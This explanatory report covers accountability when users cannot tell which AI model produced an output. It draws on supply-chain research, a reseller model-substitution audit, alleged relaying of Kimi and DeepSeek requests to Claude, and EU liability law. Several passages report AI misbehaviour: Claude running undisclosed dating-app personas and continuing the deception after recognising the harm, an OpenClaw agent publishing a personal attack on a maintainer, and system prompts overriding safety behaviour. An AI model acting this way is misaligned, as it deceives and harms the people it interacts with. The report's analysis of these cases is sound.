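# Accountability when users cannot tell which AI system produced an output

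## How an AI output reaches a user and why its source can be unknown

Most people who use artificial intelligence do so through a product, such as the help window on a shop's website or the writing aid in an email program. The product is an AI system, which contains at least one model, the trained network that generates the words or images, along with instructions, filters and an interface added by the product's makers. The company whose name is on the screen often did not make the model, and may not run the computers it works on.

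A user who asks where an answer came from is asking about several organisations, but can usually name only one of them. The user tends not to know the model identity, meaning which model produced the output, in which version and configuration, and from which supplier. This matters mainly when the output does harm and somebody has to work out who should answer for it.

In a hypothetical case, a clinic offers its patients a chatbot that it bought from a software firm. The chatbot contains a router, software that chooses which of three outside models answers each request. A patient follows wrong advice from the chatbot and is injured as a result. Nobody has told the clinic or the patient which model gave the advice.

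### The path of one request

The patient types a question into the clinic's page, which passes it to the software firm. Before any model runs, the firm's program adds text that the patient never sees, typically a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions on how the model should behave. The clinic knows which firm sold it the chatbot, and it may keep a transcript with the question, the answer and the time. The transcript includes the model's name only if the firm sends it back, and here the firm did not.

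Next the router selects one of the three models, perhaps because it is the cheapest for this kind of question or because the other two are busy. At that moment the firm's computers hold the information about which model was selected. The firm can recover it later only if an engineer set the router to log each selection with a link to the patient's conversation, and if the firm still has the log when somebody asks for it.

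The request then leaves the firm. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe the usual arrangement. The customer sends data to the supplier's API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software call on another's. The supplier runs the model on machines it controls and returns the result. Suppliers bill by the call, so a supplier very likely has some record of each call and of the model that served it, but its customer is the software firm. Cobbe and colleagues note that suppliers make few checks, if any, on who their customers are or what they intend to do. In the clinic case, the supplier might see an account number and a paragraph about somebody's symptoms, but not which clinic or patient they came from. It could match its records to the injury only if the firm gave it a time or a request number to search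 for.

Other parties can stand between the firm and the model. Cloud hosts such as Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models alongside their own. Resellers also sell access to other companies' models, with or without permission. A firm that buys through a reseller can log the model it ordered, but it does not always get that model. Answering with a different one is called model substitution, and there are recorded cases of it. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer may never receive the request. In that case, only the host that ran the model could have a log of the request.

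The answer comes back by the same route, and the firm's filters may trim or block it. Replies from an API commonly include a field with the model's name, which the firm's software can store or discard. The first place to look after the injury is therefore the firm's router log, if one exists, which can be checked against the supplier's billing records.

Looking at the chatbot again the next day is a poor way to find out what produced an earlier answer. Cobbe and colleagues point out that because data flows connect the companies, a chain may differ each time it runs, and its full structure may become apparent only once it has produced its result. Two questions the patient asks a minute apart may go to different models. On their account, the relationship between one company and the next does tend to last. The software firm's contracts with its suppliers stay in place from day to day, so somebody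 at the firm could write down a short list of possible sources, even when nobody can say which one gave a particular answer.

Outsiders have a harder time tracing an output's source. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents, dating from November 2022 to October 2026, to map a network of about 9,700 organisations (some 4,500 after they dropped names that rarely appeared). They warn that the map is incomplete because public documents omit private deals. A small vendor's contract for model access is the kind of deal that would be missing. Companies also withhold some information deliberately. A computer science professor whom Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *No One to Blame* said that "usage would almost be a trade secret", since what customers do with a company's AI reveals its target market.

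### Four questions about the source

"Where did this come from?" can mean at least four things: whether AI produced the output, which product it came from, which model and version generated it, and who was operating the system. People confuse these questions, so they can easily assume that a label or disclosure answers more of them than it does.

The label "AI-generated" rules out a human author but doesn't identify the AI product. A product's name doesn't identify the underlying model either, because companies routinely repackage each other's technology. Cobbe and colleagues mention copywriting software built on OpenAI's GPT-3 and exam-monitoring software built on Amazon's face recognition. The model is even harder to identify when a product uses a router, which can send each request to a different model.

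Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) observe in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* that developers revise their leading models without publishing schedules in advance, and that even the developers only weakly understand the resulting new capabilities and limitations. If an investigator knows a model's brand name but not its version, the version that produced the output may therefore no longer exist by the time they try to test it.

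Even an investigator who knows the exact model version cannot establish from that alone how the product behaved, because its behaviour also depends on the instructions given to the model. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, put 100 moral dilemmas to three small models and found that a system prompt could easily override the models' default safety behaviour. They also trained altered versions to break norms, and found that system prompts could either suppress or bring out the bad conduct. These artificial dilemmas were far removed from a clinic, but they show that the same model can act differently under different instructions. *Position is Power* (2025) describes how several organisations in a chain may each add a prompt, so that when a bias appears, none of them can tell whether it stems from its own prompt, an earlier one, or the combination. Even if the clinic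 learned which of the three models had answered, the fault might still lie in the software firm's instructions.

The operator is the person or organisation that put the system to work and could have stopped it. In the clinic case, the operator is easy to identify, but knowing that it is the clinic does not reveal the model. Under the EU's AI Act, the clinic would be a deployer, which uses an AI system under its own authority in its professional work. The software firm and the model suppliers would be providers, which develop an AI system or model and supply it under their own name. With agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, the operator can be harder to identify than the model. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues report that the operator of an agent built on the open-source OpenClaw software stayed unidentifiable for over a week after the agent had published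 an attack on a volunteer programmer.

### Accountability and the problem of many hands

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a regulator, a parliament or a journalist. This is narrower than the popular concept, which Bovens compares to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences do not have to follow every time, but they must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. Bovens does not count transparency as accountability, because publishing facts does not bring the actor before a forum that will examine its conduct.

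The clinic can meet only some of this definition's requirements. It can appear before a court, suffer consequences, and explain why it bought a chatbot and what checks it made. It cannot explain why the advice was wrong, and the software firm can explain only part of it if it kept no log. Not knowing which model produced the advice therefore weakens the "explain and justify" half of accountability more than the "consequences" half. A notice on the clinic's website naming all three models would add little beyond transparency, unless some body could use it to call a supplier to account.

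The problem of many hands is a much older difficulty that looks similar. Thompson named it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980): so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, describes the levels at which the problem occurs. No single person in a company makes all the development decisions, separate groups of engineers build separate parts, the finished program depends on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault instead of the code. Machine learning adds another layer, because a system may incorporate a ready-made model that many people helped build.

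When a forum cannot tell which person in an organisation was responsible, the simplest solution Bovens lists is to hold the whole organisation to account and leave it to determine which of its staff were responsible. This works well for a ministry, and it also works for the software firm where only its own engineers are involved. It does not help a forum choose among three model suppliers, because the forum does not know which supplier's model produced the output.

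Not knowing the source of an output differs from the problem of many hands, in which everyone contributed something and the difficulty is dividing the responsibility. Here, one supplier's model gave the advice and the other two suppliers had nothing to do with it, but nobody can tell which supplier's model it was. Van Hees makes a similar distinction in *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design*. Most of the literature on many hands is about who is responsible, whereas van Hees starts from cases in which particular people are responsible but others cannot identify them because evidence is missing or costs too much to gather.

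If the clinic had a perfect log naming the model, the version and the prompt, it would know the source of the output, but responsibility would still be divided. The supplier trained a general model, perhaps never meant for medicine, the firm wrote the instructions, and the clinic decided to show patients the result. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that this problem of many hands often remains even after an inquiry has found the individuals who erred, because each error looks small beside the harm. In the extreme case, on a definition that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes from *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, it is reasonable to hold the group responsible for the outcome but not to hold any member responsible.

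Researchers disagree about how much record-keeping could help. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through ready-made components as a technical challenge that people can address. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues think this view misses cases in which no effort will produce accountability until the arrangement itself changes. Their review of 15 papers, 27 interviews with AI professionals and one worked case show that practitioners recognise such conditions, but not how common they are. Cooper and colleagues seem to be right about identifying which model answered, since logging it is not a deep problem, but the doubts about assigning blame more generally are reasonable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation that uses AI may not know the risks it has taken on: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a supplier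 may not realise that it has created a risk; or the risk may arise only when several companies' components interact. Disclosure addresses only the first, because suppliers cannot disclose risks they do not know about.

### Compensation, learning and stopping the cause

To be compensated, the injured patient needs a party that is liable and able to pay, which need not be the party whose model failed. Uncertainty can still make compensation harder to get. *Diffused responsibility*, an article on AI that supports doctors' decisions, warns that responsibility can become so vague that nobody manages to establish damages or claim them, though it attributes such gaps to bad management rather than to the technology itself. If the clinic or the software firm pays, it may want recourse, the right to recover the money from another responsible party. The model's identity may then matter a good deal,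 because the firm has three suppliers and a complaint against at most one.

Learning from the incident is a separate aim, and a quick settlement does not serve it. Suppose the same model also answers questions for a pharmacy and an insurer, and each of the three businesses sees one strange reply. If their reports name only their own products, the replies will look unrelated to a regulator, who could see a pattern to investigate if all three reports named the model.

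Stopping the cause requires the most detailed information, because someone has to find the faulty part and have the power to change it. The clinic can switch off its chatbot, but that protects only its own patients. The software firm can remove the faulty model from its router if it knows which of the three is at fault; otherwise it must remove all three or keep using them. The supplier can fix a fault in the model for every customer at once, but only if it learns of the injury. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in an update to a GPT model, which could spread to countless downstream components. Cobbe and colleagues add that companies further down the chain may not notice a problem until their product malfunctions, and may then struggle to trace the source. Meanwhile, the clinic could have compensated the patient in full while the same model kept giving the same advice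 through other companies' products.

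## Recorded cases of hidden or false model identity

In the clinic example, the software firm never passes on the name of the model that answered, but nobody lies to the patient. Some recorded cases are like that, but in others a company allegedly gave its customers a false model name or let them think a person was writing to them. One of the two best-documented cases came to light because a model supplier studied its own traffic, and the other because researchers paid for thousands of test queries. Few customers can do either, so the known cases are probably a poor guide to how often this happens.

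### Kimi and DeepSeek requests answered by Claude

In its September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of silently forwarding customer requests to Anthropic's model Claude and displaying Claude's answers to people who thought they were using Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, the vast majority for its Opus models. They came through 5,380 accounts that Anthropic considers fraudulent, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

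DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, allegedly did the same thing more selectively. Many programmers reach a model through a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, which sends the model their files and instructions. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text that identified such a tool, tagged the users, and relayed requests from some of them to Claude Opus. Anthropic does not say how many. If the account is right, a reviewer who tried DeepSeek without a coding tool would have got DeepSeek's own model and seen no sign of the relaying.

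The much larger numbers that have circulated are Anthropic's totals for distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July 2026, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. A lab can write the questions for distillation itself, so these exchanges did not necessarily come from users. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic’s Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) describes all of them as user inputs, which goes further than Anthropic does.

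The people exposed were mainly the labs' own customers, and the exposure could have seriously harmed some of them. One engineer used Kimi to build an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company, and the requests that reached Anthropic contained internal code and working login credentials from several Chinese firms. Another Kimi user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, loaded surveillance-camera data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. This also exposed the person under surveillance, who was not a customer. Through DeepSeek, Anthropic received credentials for a Russian government database and the specifications of a Chinese technology company's main AI programme.

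If the account is right, Moonshot and DeepSeek must have known about the forwarding, since their own systems did it. It is less clear what the customers knew. Anthropic writes that the engineer had no way of knowing, but also that it does not know whether Moonshot notified its customers, so it is unclear how it can be sure about the engineer. Anthropic could see the requests but had to work out which company was behind the accounts, because they used false identities.

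If one of the relayed answers had caused damage, the customer would have complained to Moonshot about Kimi, while Anthropic's records would have shown an answer sent to an account apparently in Singapore. Neither record would have led an investigator to the other unless Moonshot had kept its own logs and handed them over. Anthropic reports that the services supplying this kind of access often use API credentials stolen from legitimate companies, which makes tracing harder because the billing records would then point to a company that had nothing to do with the request.

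A third lab, Xiaomi, allegedly replayed its users' conversations through Claude to make training data. The users had already received answers from Xiaomi's own MiMo models, as advertised, and Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi used Claude to answer them. A customer can therefore know which model answered a question without knowing which companies received it. Anthropic observed more than 400,000 of these replayed requests over 20 days in March and April 2026. They contained names, contact information and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. Many of those users had come through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, though Anthropic had no indication that Americans' data was exposed.

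Anthropic's account is open to question because it competes with the companies it accuses and outsiders cannot inspect the traffic it describes. The companies have not offered another version of events. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, a Taiwanese news report on the accusations, cites Bloomberg as reporting that Moonshot declined to comment and that DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours. The article also notes that Anthropic is both the accuser and the seller of Claude, and it treats the relaying as unproven throughout.

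Earlier, in July 2026, American officials claimed that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence. That claim was about how Moonshot trained a model, which outsiders cannot easily establish. The relaying charge is probably better supported, because Anthropic had the requests themselves, and a lab would not normally write test questions that contain other companies' passwords. But this depends on Anthropic having described the requests accurately and traced the accounts to the right company.

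The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported in September, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the Cyberspace Administration of China was investigating both companies. The regulator licenses AI services, polices data leaving the country and can order a product off the market without going to court. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that it summoned all seven labs accused in Anthropic's report, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot and questioned staff at both. As of 22 September, it had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

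Judging by its choice of targets, the regulator seems much more concerned that Chinese users' data may have reached an American company than that customers were told the wrong model name. Alibaba ran by far the largest campaign that Anthropic describes, with more than 151 million exchanges, but it is not the focus of the inquiry. Dellinger suggests another motive, since the inquiry became public just before a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents at which AI was on the agenda. Whatever its motive, the regulator can demand the labs' own routing records, which would settle the matter where Anthropic's records alone cannot.

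### Resellers that delivered something else

Anthropic refuses to sell in some countries, and programmers in China, Russia and Iran cannot reach OpenAI's API directly, so resellers sell access instead. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs and report the first systematic audit of them, which they carried out at CISPA, a German research centre for information security.

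The researchers began with published research, where using a reseller leaves a trace in the authors' code. Of 92 projects from two major 2024 conferences that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for these services' web addresses, found more services in the matching projects, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. They found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of the papers' authors worked in places where official access is restricted, such as China.

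A dissatisfied customer would have trouble finding anyone to complain to. Individuals whose identities were not transparent ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid Chinese company registration. Two had already closed. All 17 often changed where they got their models without giving customers details. Eleven ran on freely available software that gathers several suppliers behind one address and can route or retry requests automatically. A reseller that buys from another reseller may therefore not know which model it is selling, although someone further up the supply chain must know.

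The audit's most quoted figure, a 45.83% failure rate, comes from a much smaller group, the three services that Zhang and colleagues tested in depth between September and December 2025. They ordered eight models from each service, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as sold by one service). They gave each endpoint a fingerprint test, which infers the model from its answers to chosen questions, and 11 of the 24 failed.

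| Model ordered | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | as ordered | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | as ordered |
| GPT-5-mini | as ordered | as ordered | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | as ordered |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | as ordered | as ordered | as ordered |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | as ordered | as ordered | as ordered |
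| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | as ordered | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | as ordered | DeepSeek-Chat |

The 45.83% failure rate covers only three services, which the team chose because they were popular, open to the public and sold all the models under test, so it should not be read as the share of the reseller market that cheats. Service A failed on five of eight models, H on four and E on two. Of these 11 failures, four pointed to small open-weight models from a different developer, which most people would call fraud. In two more, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model seemed to replace its reasoning model, and one pointed to an older release of the right model. The other four pointed to a newer or larger model from the same company. Some of those four may be test errors, or a reseller using whatever model was available. Customers do not necessarily benefit from receiving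 a better model, though. Zhang and colleagues note that service A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini-2.0-flash while apparently delivering its successor.

The performance results matter more for someone like the clinic's patient. On MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing exam, Gemini-2.5-flash bought directly from Google answered 83.82% correctly. The versions sold through the three services averaged about 37%. When asked which test confirms HIV in a woman screened during labour, Google's version chose the correct antibody test, while all three resold versions chose a viral genotype test. On a set of legal questions, the resold versions' accuracy was lower by 40 points or more.

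Yet Gemini-2.5-flash, which had the worst medical results, passed the fingerprint test at all three services, as the table shows, so it was apparently the right model. Something else may have differed, such as the settings or the instructions that the services added, but Zhang and colleagues could not see inside the services and do not identify a cause. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Service A's version of Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 points below the official one, although it passed the fingerprint test and a second statistical test on the same problems found no difference from the official model's output. The fingerprint failures and the drops in accuracy are therefore partly separate findings, and the correct model name would not have protected a user from either the medical or the mathematical drop.

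Conversely, a user could receive the wrong model and notice little difference. Services A and E appeared to replace GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet accuracy on the competition problems fell only moderately. Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict how much accuracy fell. Service A charged the full official rate for GPT-5. The team estimated that a customer who paid $14.84 for 1,273 queries received output worth about $5.70.

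Researchers who relied on these services could have been harmed without noticing, and so could anyone who built on their results. A paper that reports how GPT-5 behaves may describe a different model. How often this happened is unknown. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun any of the 187 studies, partly to keep the affected researchers anonymous. They estimated that repeating the work would cost between $115,000 and $140,000, based on a guess that 30% of the papers would need it. The researchers could in principle have found out by running the same comparison with the official API, but many had used a reseller only because they had no official access.

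Anthropic reports that many resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI labs, and that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought such transcripts from data vendors. It also accuses the lab MiniMax of using a shell company to set up a reselling service that had no visible link to MiniMax and offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If this is right, the service's customers may have received the model they paid for but been deceived about who was selling it. The newsletter ChinaTalk also reported on the trade in access in *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, but cautioned that its account rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

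### Providers that switch models themselves

A company can also replace one of its own models with another. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would begin sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had selected a different one. Users noticed the switching and complained later that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on X that the system switched models message by message and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

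OpenAI did tell its users, but they had to read an announcement or suspect something and ask. Someone in acute distress is unlikely to do either. Asking which model is active also identifies only the current model, so the answer may not help a relative who reads the conversation a week later and wants to know what produced a particular reply.

Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5 described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Customers can learn from such a statement that a switch can happen, but they need a notice attached to an answer, or a record they can look up, to know whether it happened to that answer. Without either, a business comparing models might blame Fable 5 for a poor answer that the weaker model wrote.

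These cases are much milder than the alleged relaying by Moonshot. The user's data stays with the company the user chose, and that company answers for the output whichever of its models produced it, so an injured user would know whom to approach without identifying the model. The company can also log every switch. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for learning from incidents, because a user who reports a harmful reply may name the model selected on the screen, and an outside researcher who then tests that model would be examining the wrong one.

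### Products and models without a named developer

In the cases above, someone made a claim about the model, but many companies don't say which model their product uses. Some of them build the product on an open-weight model and sell it under their own brand. The Republican chairs of two US House committees have published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record reported that their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a popular coding tool.

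A company can use such a model without hiding it, and the law does not generally treat a brand name as a promise about which model a product contains. Users' exposure also differs from that of Kimi's customers, since the Chinese developer receives no user data if the American company runs the model itself. But users cannot connect a fault found in the original model with the product they are using. The company that downloaded the model knows which one it is and could easily tell them.

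The committee chairs see a security risk and recommend barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also warn that removing the models later would take years. A government buyer could not apply such a ban without knowing which model a product contains, so the proposal depends on disclosure somewhere along the supply chain.

Developers sometimes release a model under an invented name without identifying themselves. A recent example is "Ox Alpha", which turned out in August 2026 to be the work of Z.ai, the Chinese lab also known as Zhipu. This is more honest than giving a model a false identity, because users can see that the developer is undisclosed and decide whether to trust the model with anything important. They may still struggle to tell where their data is going. If an anonymous model does harm before its developer comes forward, the platform that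 offers it is the obvious party to ask.

### Dating apps that mixed models and people

Anthropic describes a group of dating apps whose users were misled about whether they were talking to an AI at all. An app studio based in China ran more than 20 of these apps, aimed them at users in the United States, and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas, all run by Claude, talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly 90 per person.

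Roughly one in four profiles belonged to a real person. The studio recruited these people as gig workers and paid them for each message, video call and social media follow. They did things Claude could not, such as appearing live on camera, which made the other profiles more convincing. For each message, a small model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. If the worker was quick enough, that reply went out in place of one from Claude. A third model produced the profile pictures.

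Anyone trying to establish the source of a single message would have to determine whether it came from Claude or from a second model, with a person choosing it from a short list. In the second case, it is not obvious what "a human wrote this" would mean. A label saying only that the app used AI would be true but of little use to a user who had just seen a real face on a video call.

Users lost money because matching and messaging used up a quota that they refilled with paid coins. Some also told the personas about serious illness or acute distress, believing that a person was listening. The studio instructed Claude never to disclose that it was automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and its software tracked users who had begun to suspect.

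Only the studio knew how the whole scheme worked. The gig workers knew that a machine was suggesting their words, but not necessarily how many of the other profiles were machines. Apple and Google reviewed the apps for their stores, but the studio had built a part of the interface that switched on only during a review. Anthropic reports that the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing or companion service, and that no single exchange revealed the scheme. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but carried on in character. This somewhat weakens Anthropic's excuse, because it had a signal in some conversations, even if it could see the pattern only by looking across many accounts.

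The studio also bought its access through Chinese resellers and rotated its accounts, so Anthropic's customer records would not have led a victim to the studio. Anthropic later banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other model suppliers, each of which had presumably seen only its own part of the operation. This information comes from Anthropic, which was describing misuse of its own product, but the company has less commercial interest in this story than in the Moonshot case because it does not make the company look especially good.

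### An agent whose operator nobody could find

When an OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer programmer, people could see the software at work but could not find out who was running it. In the Kimi case, by contrast, customers knew which company they were dealing with but were allegedly misled about the model. Nguyen and colleagues reconstruct the agent incident from public documents in *No One to Blame*.

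An AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. The whole sequence happened too fast for a human supervisor to have stepped in. The agent had GitHub and X accounts and a blog, all under an identity that could pass for human, and described itself as "a scientific coding specialist".

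Researchers have studied social media bots for years, usually assuming that a person set up the false identity in order to hide and that enough investigation will find that person. Nguyen and colleagues think this case is different because the human-seeming identity grew out of OpenClaw's standard configuration. The template supplied with the software tells the agent, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An operator could end up hidden behind such an identity without having planned it. This distinction helps in judging the operator's intentions, but the volunteer still had nobody to hold to account for more than a week.

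The missing operator also affected whom people blamed. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. These appeared mainly where people had followed a link straight to the agent's blog, and less where they had read his account or the original discussion of the code. His estimate is rough and probably not neutral, since he was the target of the attack, but it is plausible that readers who saw only the agent's version treated the agent as a party with a grievance.

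Knowing the model would not have helped the volunteer much. OpenClaw can run on models from different suppliers, and its licence disclaims liability, so the model's name would have led him to a company that had not set the agent to work on matplotlib, when he needed to know who had. That person could have come forward at any time, and the companies that hosted the agent's accounts may have held sign-up details, but a reader of the blog could not see those details or tell who the person was.

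## The view that the company facing the user should answer first

The volunteer whom the OpenClaw agent attacked had nobody to approach, but most people harmed by an AI output can name at least one company, because they bought something from it or were using its website. One proposal is that this company should pay for the harm, whichever model produced the output, and then recover what it can from its suppliers.

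The main argument for this view is that each company in the chain knows its own suppliers. If the patient's claim starts at the clinic and moves up as each company tries to get its money back, the party taking each step knows whom to ask. To sue the right model supplier directly, the patient would need the software firm's router log before knowing whether there was a case, and in much of Europe a claimant who guesses wrong owes the other side's legal costs.

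The companies closest to the user also have choices that the user lacks. The clinic decided to put a chatbot in front of patients, picked the vendor, and could have asked a nurse to check the answers. It can refuse to buy from a vendor that will not record which model answered. If the clinic cannot recover its money because it has no log, it bears a loss where it could have kept one. A business that earns money from AI answers would pay for the harmful ones as it pays its other costs, even if it had not behaved badly.

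### Bertolini's single point of claim

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, proposes such a rule for high-risk AI systems, the category on which the AI Act places its heaviest duties. Liability would be strict, so the victim would not have to show that anyone was careless. It would fall on a single operator, which Bertolini defines as the person or company that controls the system and benefits economically from it. In practice, this is the last business to come into contact with the victim.

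The operator could avoid liability only by proving force majeure, an outside event beyond its control, though Bertolini would consider an exception for victims who behaved with total recklessness. Damages would be uncapped. The reasoning is that an operator can manage the risk by estimating its exposure, insuring against it and spreading the cost over its prices, which an injured individual cannot do. Bertolini points out that EU sales law already works similarly, since a shop is generally liable to the consumer for faulty goods whatever caused the fault.

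Bertolini argues for holding a single operator liable and rejects joint and several liability, under which a victim can demand the full sum from any of the responsible parties. The Parliament had proposed joint and several liability in 2020 for systems with several operators. In the textbook example of such liability, two hunters fire at the same moment and one bullet hits a third hunter. Nobody can tell whose bullet it was, but both shooters did the same dangerous thing, so holding both liable seems fair.

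It is often harder to tell what caused an accident involving AI. Bertolini imagines an amputee with an AI-driven prosthesis who dies when his car leaves the road. He may have steered badly, the prosthesis may have misread his nerve signals, a technician may have maintained it badly, or he may have missed a maintenance appointment. Joint liability assumes that every party in the group is at least partly liable, but here some of the candidates may have had nothing to do with the accident.

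The clinic case raises both kinds of doubt. The first is about which of the three models answered. This resembles the hunters' puzzle, except that two of the suppliers had no part in the answer. The second is about whether the fault lay in the model, the software firm's instructions or the patient's description of the symptoms, which is more like the case of the wolf and the branch. Under a single-operator rule, the patient does not have to investigate either question.

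The study is less clear about who the operator would be. Bertolini would also accept using the AI Act's terms and placing liability on the provider or the deployer, preferably both. He argues that this would not bring the confusion back, because victims can tell whether they were using a branded product or dealing with a professional who was using one. The patient on the clinic's page was dealing with a professional. But if the software firm's logo also appears on that page, the patient may have two defendants, who both need insurance against the same accident. Bertolini counts this double insurance among the costs of joint liability. For victims, a second solvent defendant is probably worth that cost, but they would no longer have a single point of claim.

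Bertolini also finds no evidence that product liability has led companies to invest more in safety, which is one of the usual arguments for making sellers pay, and gives more credit to reputation and safety regulation. If this is right, we should not expect strict liability to make clinics choose much better chatbots. It might still make them keep better records, because a log helps a company recover the damages it paid even if it prevents no harm. Bertolini would write the right of recourse into the law. A single victim's loss would be too small to justify the expense of suing the manufacturer, but Bertolini notes that a company that has lost many cases over the same defect can combine them into one action. To do that, the company has to know that the same model was involved in all of them.

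The proposal is restricted to high-risk systems, and Bertolini concedes that the AI Act's test for that category leaves real uncertainty and lets the maker argue that its own system falls outside it. A chatbot that sorts emergency patients would probably be high-risk, while one that answers general questions about opening hours and colds might not be. The study recommends an independent check on the classification, so that a judge does not have to decide it after someone is injured.

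No such rule is in force. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Bertolini had argued against simply withdrawing the draft, but also against adopting it unchanged, because it would have left victims to work through each country's fault rules. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for new liability legislation, and the centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Socialist member Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal, including how to assign responsibility among companies in the AI supply chain.

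### Who is liable under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU has a new general law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (a correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December). Manufacturers can be liable even if they were not careless, but the claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. Presumptions help the claimant prove this in some cases.

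Software is a product under Article 4(1). Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, explains that this ends an old dispute and applies whether the software sits on a device or runs in the cloud. Under Article 4(10), a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has somebody else design or make it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name or trademark on it. In 2022, the Court of Justice read similar wording in the old directive broadly, holding that Philips was a producer of a coffee machine made by another company because the machine carried the Philips brand.

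The software firm in the clinic case is therefore the chatbot's manufacturer, even though it has never trained a model. The models are very likely components, a term that covers intangible items and the digital services a product needs to work. Article 8(1) makes the manufacturer liable for damage from a defective component if it built the component into the product or connected it, or allowed someone else to do so. The patient can thus claim against the firm without knowing which of the three models answered.

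| Party | When it is liable | In the clinic case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, Art. 8(1)(a) | Its product is defective, including because of a component under its control | The software firm, and perhaps the clinic if the chatbot carries its name |
| Component maker, Art. 8(1)(b) | Its component made the product defective | The supplier whose model answered, if the model was at fault |
| Importer or authorised representative, Art. 8(1)(c) | The manufacturer or component maker is outside the EU | Whoever brought a foreign chatbot or model onto the EU market, or acts for its maker there |
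| Fulfilment company, Art. 8(1)(c) | As above, and there is no importer or representative in the EU | Probably nobody, since a chatbot needs no warehouse |
| Modifier, Art. 8(2) | It substantially changed the product outside the maker's control and then supplied it | Possibly a firm that retrained somebody else's model for medical use |
| Distributor, Art. 8(3) | The claimant cannot identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month | A company that resells the finished chatbot |

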